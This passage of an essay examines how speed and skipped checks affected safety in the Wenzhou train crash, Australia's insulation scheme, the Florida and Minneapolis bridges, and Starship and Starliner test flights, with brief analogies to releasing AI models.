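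The official report defended the burial of wreckage. It concluded that railway officials had followed past practice and stopped before burying anything vital, and that the investigators had recovered all the evidence (Xin, 2011, *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*). Nobody outside the inquiry could check this. The ministry's spokesman had told reporters that he believed the explanation whether they did or not, and the ministry dismissed him on 16 August.

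Trains were running on the line again within 30 hours of the collision. Masaki Kamiura, a Japanese specialist in high-speed rail, objected that no railway should resume service until it knows the cause of an accident. But the Chinese State Council's *铁路交通事故应急救援和调查处理条例* (2007), the regulation on railway accidents, requires railways to restore normal traffic as soon as possible, as well as to report accidents promptly and accurately.

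Premier Wen Jiabao had promised an "open and transparent" investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China pledges open, transparent inquiry of train crash* (2011). The government expected the findings in September and published them on 28 December, five months after the crash. That is not long for a complex accident, since air crash investigations often take more than a year. But many Chinese internet users had already stopped believing the authorities. Radio Free Asia's *Anger Over Crash Report* quotes people who doubted the death toll and wanted a full list of names, where the report gave only numbers, though a handful of angry posts is too few to tell how common that view was.

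The list of officials blamed also drew criticism. The State Council held 54 officials responsible. Of the three it blamed most, the former railway minister Liu Zhijun and his deputy chief engineer had lost their posts before the crash over alleged corruption, and the head of CRSC had died in August. Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011) reported that no criminal penalties had been announced, although the authorities said prosecutors were investigating separately.

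Because the inquiry was state-run, its investigators could obtain recordings of the drivers and dispatchers and the internal history of the LKD2-T1, which no outsider could have demanded. Their findings against the ministry and CRSC are also fairly credible, because the state owned both and had little reason to invent faults in them. Li and colleagues later used the report and their own interviews to identify 112 contributing factors. One of these, which they say is missing from the official account, is that the rules put the driver of D3115 under the dispatcher and the station operator at the same time.

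The inquiry is weaker evidence on matters where the government had something to protect, such as which senior officials had insisted on the pace. It also left out technical details that other engineers would need. China Real Time Report noted that the investigators did not explain exactly how lightning could disable the device, or which lines of software produced the wrong messages. David Shipley, who sold Chinese-made trains in Europe and so had an interest in seeing the matter settled, told the South China Morning Post ("China's rail exports 'hinge on probe'") that only an open and independent investigation could credibly improve safety. Many countries already have independent bodies that investigate aviation accidents.

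### Recalling a fault that several lines shared

The day after the crash, the railway minister ordered a two-month safety check of the whole network, according to the timeline in Xin. On 10 August the State Council decided to lower train speeds. Trains that could run at 350 km/h slowed to 300, and those that could run at 250 slowed to 200. The government also suspended approvals of new high-speed lines.

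Lower speeds give drivers and automatic brakes more room when something unexpected goes wrong, although they would not have prevented the Wenzhou collision, since D301 was travelling at 99 km/h. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a train at 200 km/h needs about 36 per cent less track to stop than one at 250. Slowing down is a sensible precaution for a railway that does not yet know what other faults it has. The safety check suggested that there were many, and an internal ministry report in September listed nearly 170 problems with high-speed trains, some of them in manufacturing.

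Xin reported that the ministry had recalled all the flawed equipment and modified the controls on the Ningbo–Wenzhou line, the Guangzhou–Zhuhai line and the line along Hainan's east coast. Xin gave no date for the modifications, but the Ningbo–Wenzhou line reopened before the designers had admitted the flaw, so trains probably ran past unmodified equipment for at least a few days.

Passengers in Hainan, at the other end of the country, had therefore faced the same danger as those at Wenzhou. When several lines use a standard design, they all share any fault the designers missed, and the same kind of storm can trigger it on any of them. An AI model that thousands of businesses build into their products has the same drawback.

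Standard designs are also a safeguard, because what engineers learn on one line applies to the others. Once they understood the fault at Wenzhou, they knew where else to look and what to change. If each line had bought a different system, Hainan would have escaped this fault but might have had another, with less operating experience to reveal it and no repair from another line to copy. Standardisation favours safety when the shared design has been thoroughly tested and other lines learn of faults quickly. In 2011 the Chinese railways had not tested the shared design thoroughly, and other lines learned of the fault only after people had died.

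There may have been earlier warnings. An anonymous insider quoted in Zhengzhou Evening News said that trains on the new Beijing–Shanghai line had stopped several times after it opened that summer, and that experts had blamed disordered data in the control system. That line used different equipment, so the stoppages may have had nothing to do with the fault at Wenzhou. But near misses like these could have prompted a wider check of signalling software weeks before the collision.

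### The record since 2011

In 2013 the government broke up the Ministry of Railways. A state company took over the trains, and a new National Railway Administration became the safety regulator. Dong had recommended a separate safety authority the year before. The regulator's powers now cover the part of the industry that failed at Wenzhou. The Ministry of Transport's *铁路设备质量安全监督管理办法* (2023), a set of rules on railway equipment safety, requires companies that make signal control software and equipment to hold a licence. The industry also adopted European railway safety standards, a process that *Review of Practices of Safety Assurance in Chinese Railway* (2015) describes from the positions of supplier, assessor and regulator. A licence or a standard doesn't prove that anyone tested a particular product well, but an institute that kept no proper design documents would find it harder to get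 the licence or meet the standard.

The network has since grown to about five times its length in June 2011. In September 2017 the fastest trains between Beijing and Shanghai began running at 350 km/h, the top speed the railways had given up after the crash. No collision like the one at Wenzhou has happened since. The most serious accident on a high-speed line in that time was in June 2022, when a train in Guizhou province hit a landslide and derailed, killing the driver.

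The railway has probably become safer since the collision, though one collision is very little to go on. As a rough calculation, if the whole network of June 2011 had been in use for three years, it would have accumulated about 30,000 kilometre-years of service before the collision. At an average length of 30,000 km, the network would have accumulated another 450,000 in the 15 years since. If the danger per kilometre had stayed the same throughout, a single collision would have had only about a 1 in 16 chance of falling in the earlier period.

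The reason is harder to establish. The programme may have learned from its failure, since engineers corrected the equipment and the government separated the regulator from the operator. Or it may just have slowed down until its checking caught up. Carnegie Endowment (2011), an American think tank, had argued within weeks of the crash that China's ambitions had outpaced its ability to plan, operate and staff such projects safely. If so, some of the problem would have eased without any reform, as the engineers hired in a rush gained experience.

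Investment in railway infrastructure fell from over 700 billion yuan in 2010 to 469 billion in 2011, and construction almost stopped after July. If the slowdown alone had kept passengers safe, collisions should have increased when fast building and higher speeds returned, but they have not. Lasting changes to equipment and regulation, which the pause gave people time to make, probably account for a good part of the improvement.

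The pause was only partly a safety decision. In *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?*, Yang and Cao (2012) reported that the government admitted expanding the network too quickly, but also that the ministry was deep in debt and struggling to borrow. Its lenders had begun to hold back for reasons of their own, so nobody can tell how long the ministry would have stopped building if it had had the money to continue.

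## Inquiries into a rushed insulation scheme and a fast-built bridge

China's railway builders worked fast and also skipped checks, so we can't tell from the Wenzhou collision what speed does by itself. Three other public projects help to separate the effects of speed from those of skipped checks. An Australian home insulation scheme and a footbridge project in Florida both led to deaths. In Minneapolis, a new ten-lane road bridge opened less than 14 months after the old one collapsed, and it is still in use.

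### Insulating a million homes in a year

In February 2009, during the global financial crisis, the Australian government announced that it would pay for ceiling insulation in about 2.7 million homes. The Home Insulation Program had a budget of A$2.8 billion over two and a half years. Its main purpose was to create jobs quickly for less skilled building workers, and saving energy came second.

An industry body told a 2010 inquiry by the Parliament of Australia that installers had insulated 65,000 to 70,000 existing homes a year before the scheme, with little regulation. Under the scheme, installers insulated about 1.1 million homes in roughly a year, which would have taken 16 years at the old pace. The number of firms rose from around 200 to 10,834.

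The Australian National Audit Office's *Home Insulation Program* (2010) shows how the need for quick spending and a required start date of 1 July 2009 for the main phase shaped the safety decisions. The environment department wanted five years to carry out the scheme, but the government refused because the money would have arrived too late to counter the recession. The official coordinating the stimulus told departments to cut red tape and start as soon as possible. The environment department settled how the scheme would work only in early April, which left less than three months to set up computer systems and hire staff.

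The insulation scheme's problems began with consultation. *Best Laid Plans* (Padula, 2017) reports that officials working on the early design had instructions not to consult the industry. The department consulted widely after the announcement, but left out the electrical trade when it decided what supervisors needed to know.

It also changed who received the money. In a small early phase, householders claimed a rebate after the work, and the department took up to eight weeks to pay them. From July the government paid installers directly, which was faster, and set no limit on each installer's number of claims. Most householders now paid nothing. The department still expected them to check the work, although few people can judge insulation in their own roof space.

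The department also had a national training course developed but did not make it compulsory. Supervisors needed industry experience, a qualification in an approved trade, or insulation training. The people they supervised needed only a general construction safety card. A royal commission, a public inquiry led by the barrister Ian Hanger, later criticised the use of supervision in place of training, as Architecture & Design reported.

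The department also allowed reflective foil. Foil conducts electricity, so a metal staple driven through a cable can make a whole sheet live. New Zealand had excluded foil from a similar scheme, partly because three people had died in 2007 while fitting it under their own floors.

In April 2009, before the launch, state and territory agencies warned the department that such a large scheme would increase the risk of poor work by unskilled installers. The department's own assessment that month listed 18 high or extreme risks, and its concerns included fire and safety. But the department assured the minister that its plans were sufficient. The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws* quotes Hanger's finding that the risk work dealt with risks to the government and not to the installers. That helps explain how the department could identify so many risks and still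 send untrained people into roofs with live wiring.

The department relied on inspections to catch bad work afterwards, as an organisation with a deploy-fast culture would. But most of the inspection programme wasn't ready at launch. The first death of an installer was in October 2009. The auditors' chronology shows when the main safeguards took effect.

| Safeguard | Took effect |
|---|---|
| Most inspections and audits | From mid-August 2009 |
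| Proof that supervisors met the competence rules | 1 September 2009 |
| Covers to keep insulation off recessed lights, and a ban on metal staples for all products | 2 November 2009 |
| Compulsory risk assessment forms | 1 December 2009 |
| List of approved products | 23 December 2009 |
| Suspension of foil | 9 February 2010 |
| Competence rules for every installer | 12 February 2010 |

Each change was sensible, but some took months to prepare. Meanwhile, the government was paying for about 150,000 installations a month, so each month of delay let roughly that many more go ahead under the old rules. The auditors found that claims and complaints had overwhelmed the department by November.

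The early phase might have served as a staged release. It covered about 73,000 homes, and the department checked the claims for them reasonably well. But the department was designing the main phase at the same time, and that phase changed who received the money, which changed how installers behaved. A good result from the early phase would therefore have been weak evidence about the main one.

### Four deaths and a very large recall

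Four young installers died between October 2009 and February 2010. According to Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures*, three died by electrocution and one of heat exhaustion, and the scheme led to 224 house fires. The death rate was about one for every 275,000 homes. At the old pace of work, the same rate would have meant about one death every four years, and few people would have noticed a pattern. Because the scheme moved so fast, the deaths occurred within about four months, and the department had too little time to correct its rules between them.

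The government ended the scheme on 19 February 2010 and began what was in effect a recall. It planned to inspect about 50,000 homes with foil insulation and at least 150,000 others, together nearly a fifth of the total, at an estimated cost of A$424 million. The insulation itself had cost A$1.45 billion. By October 2010 inspectors had made more than 95,000 safety inspections, according to International Business Times' *Feds maintain home insulation issues were resolved, defend ministers’ role*.

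The remedy for foil was to remove it or fit safety switches. Contractors removed the foil from 36 per cent of the first 1,526 homes in the main foil programme. Of the foil-insulated homes inspected, 17 per cent had electrical faults that predated the insulation. In a separate set of 13,808 inspections, mostly to look for fraud and poor work, 29 per cent of roofs had some defect. That figure includes minor faults and probably overstates the problem, because inspectors chose some of the roofs on suspicion.

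According to SBS, Hanger concluded that the installers would not have died if the government had designed and run the scheme properly. He also wrote that no one could single out one error, according to *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented* (2014). A government of the rival party had set up his inquiry after campaigning on the scheme's failure. In *The Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Program*, Menadue objected that state governments were responsible for workplace safety and that Hanger had shifted the blame to the national government.

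The states did have that job, but the national government created the sudden demand and set the conditions for taking part, and the states had warned it about unskilled labour. The auditors, who reported while the party that created the scheme was still in power, also found that the department had let the stimulus override risk management.

The government's defence is that a five-year programme would have been too slow to respond to a recession. The auditors accepted that jobs mattered, and estimated that the scheme had created 6,000 to 10,000 of them, close to the 9,800 expected. But the scheme closed early, which cut those jobs short and hurt many insulation businesses.

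### The error in the Florida footbridge

Florida International University (FIU) wanted a footbridge over an eight-lane road in Miami that carried about 60,000 vehicles a day. To keep the road open, builders cast the 53-metre main span alongside and then moved it into place on wheeled transporters. The move took eight hours on 10 March 2018, and traffic was running again that evening. On 15 March the span fell on the cars below, killing a worker and five people in vehicles.

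*Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), attributes the collapse to design mistakes by FIGG Bridge Engineers. Investigators ruled out the concrete, the steel and the equipment as causes, and they did not blame the fast construction method.

The span was a truss, a frame of triangles, with one row of concrete supports down the middle. If any support failed, the whole span would come down. At the north end, a sloping support pushed sideways against the deck, and the joint between them had to resist that push. FIGG had several computer models. The one of the completed bridge produced the largest forces at the two ends, but FIGG used the other models for every joint. The true force on the north joint was nearly twice what FIGG had calculated.

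FIGG also overestimated how much force the joint could bear. Leaving aside any natural bond between the two concrete surfaces, as FIGG did, the joint's resistance to sliding is

V = μ(Af + P).

Here A is the area of the steel bars crossing the joint, f is the stress at which the steel starts to yield, P is the force pressing the surfaces together, and μ is a friction factor, which FIGG set at 1. Much of P comes from the weight of the bridge. As a safety margin, designers normally multiply weight by 1.25 where it strains a part. Where weight helps a part hold, they should count no more than its actual value, and preferably only 0.9 of it. FIGG also multiplied the weight by 1.25 when calculating P, which overstated the joint's strength.

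### A review that left out the joints

Florida's transport department required an independent firm to review the design because the bridge type was unusual. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices and had not budgeted for an outside firm. When the department insisted, in June 2016, FIGG asked for bids. The engineering firm Louis Berger first offered a thorough review for $110,000 over ten weeks. Two rivals bid $85,000 and $63,000, and Louis Berger then agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks.

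Louis Berger's engineer modelled the finished bridge as one structure but did not analyse the joints or the stages of construction, although the forces on the span changed each time the builders moved it or altered its supports. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints but that the budget and time did not allow it. The firm still certified that the plans met the requirements.

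The firm was also unqualified to review complex concrete bridges. The transport department had rejected its application in 2013 but mistakenly listed the firm as approved on the department's website. The department's manual didn't explicitly require reviewers to check every joint, and the NTSB concluded that a qualified reviewer following such a rule might have prevented the collapse.

### Why the cracks did not stop the work

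The bridge's builders had nearly three weeks to act on signs of damage. On 24 February, as workers removed the temporary supports in the casting yard, they heard a loud crack and found damage at the weak joint. The damage grew much worse on 10 March, after the move, when a crew loosened steel rods inside the sloping support. Two days later the main contractor, MCM, sent FIGG photographs and said that some of the cracks were large and worrying. Some cracks were more than 40 times as wide as engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete.

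FIGG replied that there was no safety issue. On 14 March, the firm supplying the crew for the next repair wrote that FIGG needed to analyse the bridge before anyone did more work. MCM answered that the firm had misunderstood, because FIGG had already confirmed that the cracks were safe.

At nine the next morning, FIGG's lead engineer met representatives of MCM, the university, the transport department and the inspection firm, Bolton, Perez. He had looked at the cracks an hour earlier and, according to the inspectors' minutes, said they looked more significant in person than in the photographs. But he told the meeting there was no safety concern. Nobody closed the road, and the bridge fell at 1:46 that afternoon.

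The warning reached everyone who needed it, but they all relied on the judgement of the firm whose calculations were wrong. If FIGG believed its own figures, it had reason to think the joint was strong and to look for a harmless cause. An engineer from outside the project would have had less reason to trust those figures.

The cracks had been smaller before the crew loosened the rods, so FIGG attempted a rollback by telling the crew to tighten the rods again. FIGG saw this as restoring an earlier condition, not as a design change, which would have needed a fresh review. But cracked concrete doesn't recover its strength, and the span now rested on different supports. Tightening the rods pushed the joint sideways about 1.6 times as hard as it pressed the joint together. The firm Bolton, Perez said that someone at the meeting had asked for a review of the repairs before anyone carried them out,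 but the crew was already setting up.

FIGG staged the repair by telling the crew to add force in steps of 50,000 pounds, watch the cracks and stop if they grew. An inspector on the deck saw no growth, but the span collapsed immediately after the crew tightened the rods. The repair therefore failed two of the four conditions, because nobody noticed the danger in time and nobody had limited the exposure, with drivers waiting at a red light under the bridge.

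The same project had a much better stopping rule five days earlier, when the span was moved. FIGG had set a limit of half a degree on how far the span could twist, whereas nobody had set a similar limit for the cracks. A monitor displayed the twist continuously, and when the span exceeded the limit as it touched a support, the movers stopped at once and corrected it in about ten minutes. They did not need a meeting because everyone had agreed beforehand on the limit and on what to do if the span exceeded it.

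Several organisations could have closed the road. The transport department had full authority over it, and FIGG's lead engineer had a legal duty to protect the public. The university could suspend work, and Bolton, Perez could act jointly with the university and the department. MCM and FIGG had both arranged closures before. Because authority was shared so widely, each could leave the decision to another. *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a commentary from the American Society of Civil Engineers, highlights the importance of defining roles and responsibilities in complex projects.

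The NTSB recommended more specifically that, as soon as anyone finds structural cracks during construction, those in charge close the bridge and the road beneath it until the whole span has temporary support. Following this rule would sometimes mean closing a road for a harmless crack. That seems acceptable, because an unnecessary closure disrupts traffic for some hours and can be reversed.

### Replacing the I-35W bridge

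The bridge carrying the I-35W highway over the Mississippi in Minneapolis collapsed on 1 August 2007. A local chamber of commerce estimated that the loss of the crossing cost businesses more than half a million dollars a day, according to a teaching case by Vested (2022). The governor asked for a new bridge within 18 months, about as long as engineers often need just to decide what such a project should include. The replacement opened on 18 September 2008.

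The project saved time mainly through the form of its contract and by doing several things at once. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *I-35W Bridge over the Mississippi design-build completed project* states that the contract was let on 19 September 2007, seven weeks after the collapse. It was a $234 million design-build contract, in which one team both designs and builds, so construction could begin when only part of the detailed design was complete, as the department's *I-35W St. Anthony Falls Bridge* explains. *Building St. Anthony Falls Bridge*, by the contractor Flatiron, reports that workers cast the main span as 120 separate segments on a closed stretch of the highway beside the river. This let them make parts of the span before the piers were ready.

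The department kept control of the checking. It set the standards that the design had to meet, which MnDOT's *Design-build contracting* describes as the owner's part in such a contract. It also hired other firms to watch the builders. SRF Consulting's *I-35W Bridge Design-Build Oversight* lists design review, construction inspection and checks on materials among the services that SRF and a partner provided. The new bridge also has several levels of structural redundancy, according to MnDOT, so other parts can carry the load if one fails, whereas the Florida span had no redundancy.

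These records come from organisations with an interest in presenting the project well. They show that the department paid for independent checks, but not how many mistakes the checkers found or whether the bridge would have been safe without the checks. The builders may have made fewer mistakes than FIGG did.

### Overlapping a check and omitting it

The Florida footbridge was also a design-build project, so that form of contract can't explain why only one bridge fell. In Minneapolis the owner hired the design reviewer, but in Florida the designer chose its own, a firm that had just lowered its price to win the work. Florida also had independent inspectors during construction, who documented the cracks carefully, but they couldn't replace the missing check of the joints.

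Safety checks can often run alongside other work. A reviewer can study the foundation drawings while designers are still working on the deck, and builders can pour the foundations once that review is complete. Louis Berger's reviews overlapped in this way, and the firm certified the foundations in September 2016 and the main structure the following February. The harm came from leaving the joints and the construction stages out of the reviews, not from the overlap.

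The difference is easy to miss on a schedule, because overlapping work and omitting it both bring the finish date forward. Suppose a review needs 400 hours of an engineer's time. Two engineers may finish it in roughly half as many weeks as one, with some time lost to coordination. If the client instead halves the budgeted hours, the review also finishes early, but 200 hours of checking never happen. Telling the two apart requires comparing what reviewers examined before and after the schedule was shortened.

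Adding staff does not shorten every step. The plans for the Florida bridge required the concrete to reach a set strength before workers tightened the steel inside it, and more workers would not make the concrete harden faster. An organisation can train thousands of people at once, but each of them still needs the full course.

Checks also have to finish before the people they protect are in danger. The joints in the Florida bridge needed review before the span hung over traffic, and each Australian installer needed training before their first job. The department could have trained installers between February and June 2009, while its staff built the payment system, and started the main phase with however many were ready. Fewer people would have found work in July, and the government would have had to accept a slower stimulus. Schemes in New Zealand and the Australian state of Victoria made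 training compulsory and introduced lists of approved products early, though both schemes were smaller and slower.

The power to stop a project matters as much as the order of its steps. The Australian government could end its scheme at any time, but the department responsible for safety also had to spend the money quickly, and it did not formally tell the minister when it ran short of staff. In Minneapolis, the owner's reviewers answered to the organisation that could reject a design. A company can hold back an AI model, as OpenAI has done, only if somebody has similar authority over its release. However, a successful project is poor evidence of how people would use that authority in a dispute, because they may never have faced the hardest decision.

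### The projects that nobody investigates

Governments hold inquiries into failures, so reading inquiries gives a distorted picture of fast programmes. Suppose nine in ten public projects have a tight deadline and these deadlines do no harm. About nine in ten failed projects would still have had one. Someone who read only the inquiries would find haste in almost every case and might blame it, without knowing that the successful projects were just as rushed.

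Florida gave the NTSB three examples of bridge work where engineers had responded to damage in time. They take up only a few lines in the NTSB's report on the FIU bridge, where nobody stopped work. In Clearwater in 2004, engineers added emergency supports and counterweights to an unfinished bridge with severe cracks in a pier. In St Petersburg in 2015, they abandoned a repair when concrete began to break away. In Orlando in April 2018, a month after the FIU collapse, inspectors ordered props for a cracked pier.

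The same report counts 2,304 state and local transport projects in Florida from 2014 to 2018, including 134 that the state ran as design-build contracts. It does not give the number that had serious faults, so readers cannot use it to calculate a failure rate for fast projects or compare that rate with the one for slower projects. Choosing the I-35W bridge as a success has the opposite bias, because people write teaching cases about projects that turned out well.

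Inquiries sometimes contain a useful comparison. In Florida, a bridge project under one designer had a clear limit for twisting but none for cracks, and work stopped only for the twisting. But one comparison isn't enough to estimate how often such limits prevent accidents elsewhere, which would require a record of every attempt, including the uneventful ones.

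## Flight-test records: Starship, Starliner and NASA's cheap missions

Spaceflight comes close to providing such a record. A large rocket can't take off unnoticed, so outsiders know about successful launches as well as failures, and engineers collect measurements from nearly every flight. But there are few flights. Starship, the largest rocket ever built, had flown 15 times by mid-November 2026.

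SpaceX, the American company run by Elon Musk, makes Starship. A 33-engine booster called Super Heavy lifts the vehicle for the first few minutes and then returns to Earth. The upper stage, which engineers call the ship, continues into space. SpaceX wants to reuse both stages, catching them with mechanical arms on the launch tower.

### Flying to find out what breaks

Most makers of large rockets try to fix every fault before launch because each rocket is so expensive. SpaceX builds Starship prototypes one after another, launches one when its engineers expect to learn enough from it, and accepts that it will lose many. Nobody has flown on one. The 13th flight was the first to release working satellites (Boyle, 2026, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*).

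The case for this method is that engineers can't reproduce some flight conditions on the ground. On Starship's seventh flight, in January 2025, vibrations several times stronger than those in ground tests caused fuel leaks and a fire, and the ship exploded. More months on a test stand might not have revealed the problem.

The first flight, in April 2023, is better evidence for the critics. The exhaust tore up the concrete under the rocket and threw pieces across the surrounding land. SpaceX had begun building a water-cooled steel plate to protect the ground. Musk said afterwards that the plate wasn't ready in time, and that the company had wrongly judged from an engine test that the concrete would survive one launch. Other launch sites had used trenches and water to handle exhaust for decades, so SpaceX damaged its launch pad learning something the industry largely knew.

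The same flight exposed a more serious fault. When the rocket began to tumble, its self-destruct system took about 40 seconds to break it up. The company bears the loss when an engine fails, but the self-destruct system protects people on the ground, and it has to work on the flights when engines fail. Engineers therefore need to prove that a safeguard like this works before launch, even in a programme that expects to lose the rocket.

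### Failures declared in advance

The FAA, which certifies airliners, also licenses commercial launches. For launches, it judges only the danger to the public and leaves it to the company to make sure the rocket works. After a failure, it can rule that a mishap has occurred and require an investigation. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) lists three of the nine triggers: hazardous debris outside the defined areas, failure to complete a launch or re-entry as planned, and the malfunction of a safety-critical system.

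Under the second trigger alone, almost every flight in a programme like Starship's could count as a mishap, so the rules let the company name specific failures before launch that the test may cause. Those the FAA approves need no investigation, as long as nobody outside the programme suffers serious injury or property damage and dangerous debris stays inside the area set beforehand.

For the fourth flight, in June 2024, the FAA approved three such failures during the ship's return: failure of the heat shield, loss of flap control under high air pressure, and engine failure during the landing burn. The exemption applies only to failures declared in advance. When both stages broke up on the ninth flight, in May 2025, the FAA ordered an investigation of the ship only, because SpaceX had declared the booster's failure but not the ship's.

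Besides saving paperwork, the list shows whether a company had really planned to take the risk that led to an explosion. Any company can claim afterwards that it was running a useful experiment. The limit on twisting in the Florida bridge move worked for a similar reason, since everyone had agreed on it before anyone had a motive to argue. But the FAA approves the list on grounds of public safety only, so a company could declare a failure from which it will learn nothing.

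### Who investigates the rest

When the FAA requires an investigation, the company leads it. The FAA oversees the work, takes part at every step and approves the final report, including the corrective actions. The company can fly again once the FAA has approved the report, or sooner if the FAA decides that another launch would not endanger the public.

SpaceX has the measurements and employs the people who designed the engines, so an outside team would need months to catch up. But SpaceX also wants to fly soon, and it writes the first account of what went wrong. An outside investigator, such as the evaluator METR in its 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents, has less reason to accept a convenient explanation.

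The public has little way to judge how well the arrangement works. One of the ship's engines failed on the 12th flight, in May 2026, and SpaceX wrote that it had made changes to address "the interconnected causes". It did not say what they were, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026). The FAA's engineers presumably know more, but the public has to trust them.

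### Starship flight by flight

SpaceX has flown three versions of the rocket.

| Flight | Date | Version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2023 | 1 | Rocket tumbled and broke up after about four minutes |
| 2 | November 2023 | 1 | Both stages exploded after separating |
| 3 | March 2024 | 1 | Ship reached space; both stages broke up on the way down |
| 4–6 | June–November 2024 | 1 | Both stages came down under control; the tower caught a booster for the first time |
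| 7 | January 2025 | 2 | Tower caught the booster; ship exploded on the way up |
| 8 | March 2025 | 2 | Tower caught the booster; ship broke up on the way up |
| 9 | May 2025 | 2 | Ship reached space; both stages broke up on the way down |
| 10–11 | August and October 2025 | 2 | Both stages came down under control |
| 12 | May 2026 | 3 | Ship came down as planned; booster crashed into the sea |
| 13 | July 2026 | 3 | Ship released working satellites; both stages came down at sea |
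| 14 | September 2026 | 3 | Ship reached orbit for the first time; booster came down at sea |
| 15 | November 2026 | 3 | Tower caught a ship for the first time; booster exploded |

The investigation of Starship's first flight produced 63 corrective actions, including changes to prevent leaks and fires, a stronger launch pad and more testing of the self-destruct system. The second flight led to 17, ten for the ship and seven for the booster. The drop is encouraging but doesn't measure safety, because the actions can range from adding a review meeting to redesigning a launch pad.

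SpaceX then had three good flights in a row with version 1, but lost the ship on each of the first three flights of version 2. The version 3 booster crashed on its first flight. Each redesign undid part of the rocket's reliability growth. Fixes carried over only partly, even though the same company was building the same kind of rocket with much of the same staff.

The FAA made its most contested decision on 28 February 2025, when it allowed the eighth flight to go ahead while the investigation into the seventh was still open. The seventh flight's ship had exploded six weeks earlier. The eighth flight took off on 6 March, and its ship broke up at a similar point on the way up. The FAA closed the review of the seventh flight three weeks later.

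SpaceX concluded that vibration caused the first failure and a failed engine part caused the second. If so, waiting for the paperwork would not have saved the second ship. By February the engineers also had a probable cause for the first failure and had modified the ship. The decision was weaker on the flight path, because the eighth flight followed a similar route over the Caribbean and again dropped debris near busy air routes. The FAA could not count on one repair to prevent every other kind of explosion, so it needed to plan for another failure.

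The May 2026 mishap was milder. When the ship fired its engines to separate from the booster, the heat damaged the booster and the thrust pushed it into an unexpected position. Five of the booster's engines then failed to relight as it came down, and it hit the Gulf of Mexico at high speed. The FAA also blamed "erroneous engine alarm system settings". SpaceX identified four corrective actions, and the FAA closed the case on 13 July, 52 days after the flight.

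Engines continued to fail after that. On the 13th flight, 11 days later, some of the booster's engines again did not fire as planned for the landing. On the 14th, 31 of 33 engines relit for the first burn of the return and 11 of 13 for the landing, according to SpaceX's summary in David (2026, *SpaceX Report*). One of the ship's engines also shut down early, as one had in May. These failures may have had several different causes.

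SpaceX had planned the 14th flight well for this kind of trouble. The ship first flew a path that would bring it back down even if everything aboard failed. Controllers committed it to orbit only after confirming that the three engines needed for the remaining burns were healthy.

The 15th flight lifted off on 13 November 2026 and ended with the tower catching a ship back from orbit for the first time. PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026) reported that the booster exploded shortly after liftoff, so SpaceX missed the double catch it had hoped for. SpaceX said a guidance issue had made the booster abort its catch, according to Space.com's *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch due to guidance issue* (2026). The ship can now reach orbit, deliver satellites and return, but the booster has failed on two of the four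 flights of the current version.

### The people under the flight path

Flying without a crew protects astronauts, but a test flight can still endanger people on other aircraft. The FAA had predicted that Starship would cause "minor or minimal" disruption to air traffic. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) uses flight data and recordings to show how airliners scrambled to avoid debris from the two Starships that exploded in early 2025. After one of the explosions, a jet with 283 passengers was running low on fuel, so its pilot declared an emergency and crossed a designated debris zone to reach an airport. The March explosion disrupted about 240 flights, and more than two dozen had to divert.

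The FAA closes some airspace before a launch and marks out further zones, called debris response areas, which stay open to traffic unless the rocket fails. This spares airlines a long detour for every launch, but when a rocket explodes, controllers have to clear the zone while debris is falling.

In December 2025, SpaceX disputed similar reporting in the *Wall Street Journal*, saying that no aircraft had been at risk and that all debris had stayed inside response areas agreed beforehand. No debris hit an aircraft, and the FAA reported no injuries from the seventh flight and one case of minor damage to a car, in the Turks and Caicos Islands. But a pilot who has to choose between falling debris and running out of fuel is clearly at some risk, even if neither harms the aircraft.

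The FAA's actions suggest that it took the danger more seriously than SpaceX did. For the ninth flight, it nearly doubled the length of the closed zone and made SpaceX launch at a quieter time of day. In 2026 it warned that rocket launches could "significantly reduce safety" for aircraft. It never suspended SpaceX's licence, though the law allows it to do that to protect the public.

Outsiders can't settle the argument, because the best evidence is secret. Two weeks after Starship exploded on its seventh flight, SpaceX gave the FAA its report. Vogell and Philip (2026) obtained a heavily redacted copy for *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*. It showed that the company had tracked the debris partly with videos shot by cruise passengers and hotel guests. The FAA refused to release anything that would indicate where the pieces fell. SpaceX plans up to 76 launches a year, so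 even a small chance of hitting an aircraft on each flight would add up.

### Two astronauts on Starliner

In 2014 NASA hired two companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, so that it would still have one if the other had problems. SpaceX's capsule, Crew Dragon, first carried a crew in 2020. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, first did so on 5 June 2024, when it launched with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days.

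As the capsule neared the station, its software stopped using five of its thrusters, the small engines that steer it, although they had not broken. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) explains that the pressure in their combustion chambers had gone outside the software's limits. Starliner could no longer move forward and had only partial control over where it pointed. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the five thrusters, and the capsule docked.

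Heat was the main cause. It boiled some of the oxidiser, which thrusters need to burn their fuel, before the oxidiser reached the combustion chamber. The heat also made soft seals in the valves swell and narrow the passage, so even less oxidiser got through. The seals were too loosely held because of a flaw in the valves' design and manufacture.

NASA brought Starliner home empty in September 2024 rather than risk the crew, and Wilmore and Williams returned on a Crew Dragon the following March. During the empty descent a different thruster failed, leaving a single thruster to control the capsule's rotation around one axis. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA's investigators wrote that losing that thruster too "would have resulted in a loss of crew".

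### Anomalies without a cause

Starliner had shown several warning signs. Boeing and NASA had flown it twice without a crew, which amounts to a staged release. In 2019, a coding error made the capsule fire its thrusters at the wrong time, which cut the first flight short. Stuck valves stopped a 2021 attempt to launch the second flight. That flight reached the station the next year, but three thrusters failed on the way, according to Aerospace America.

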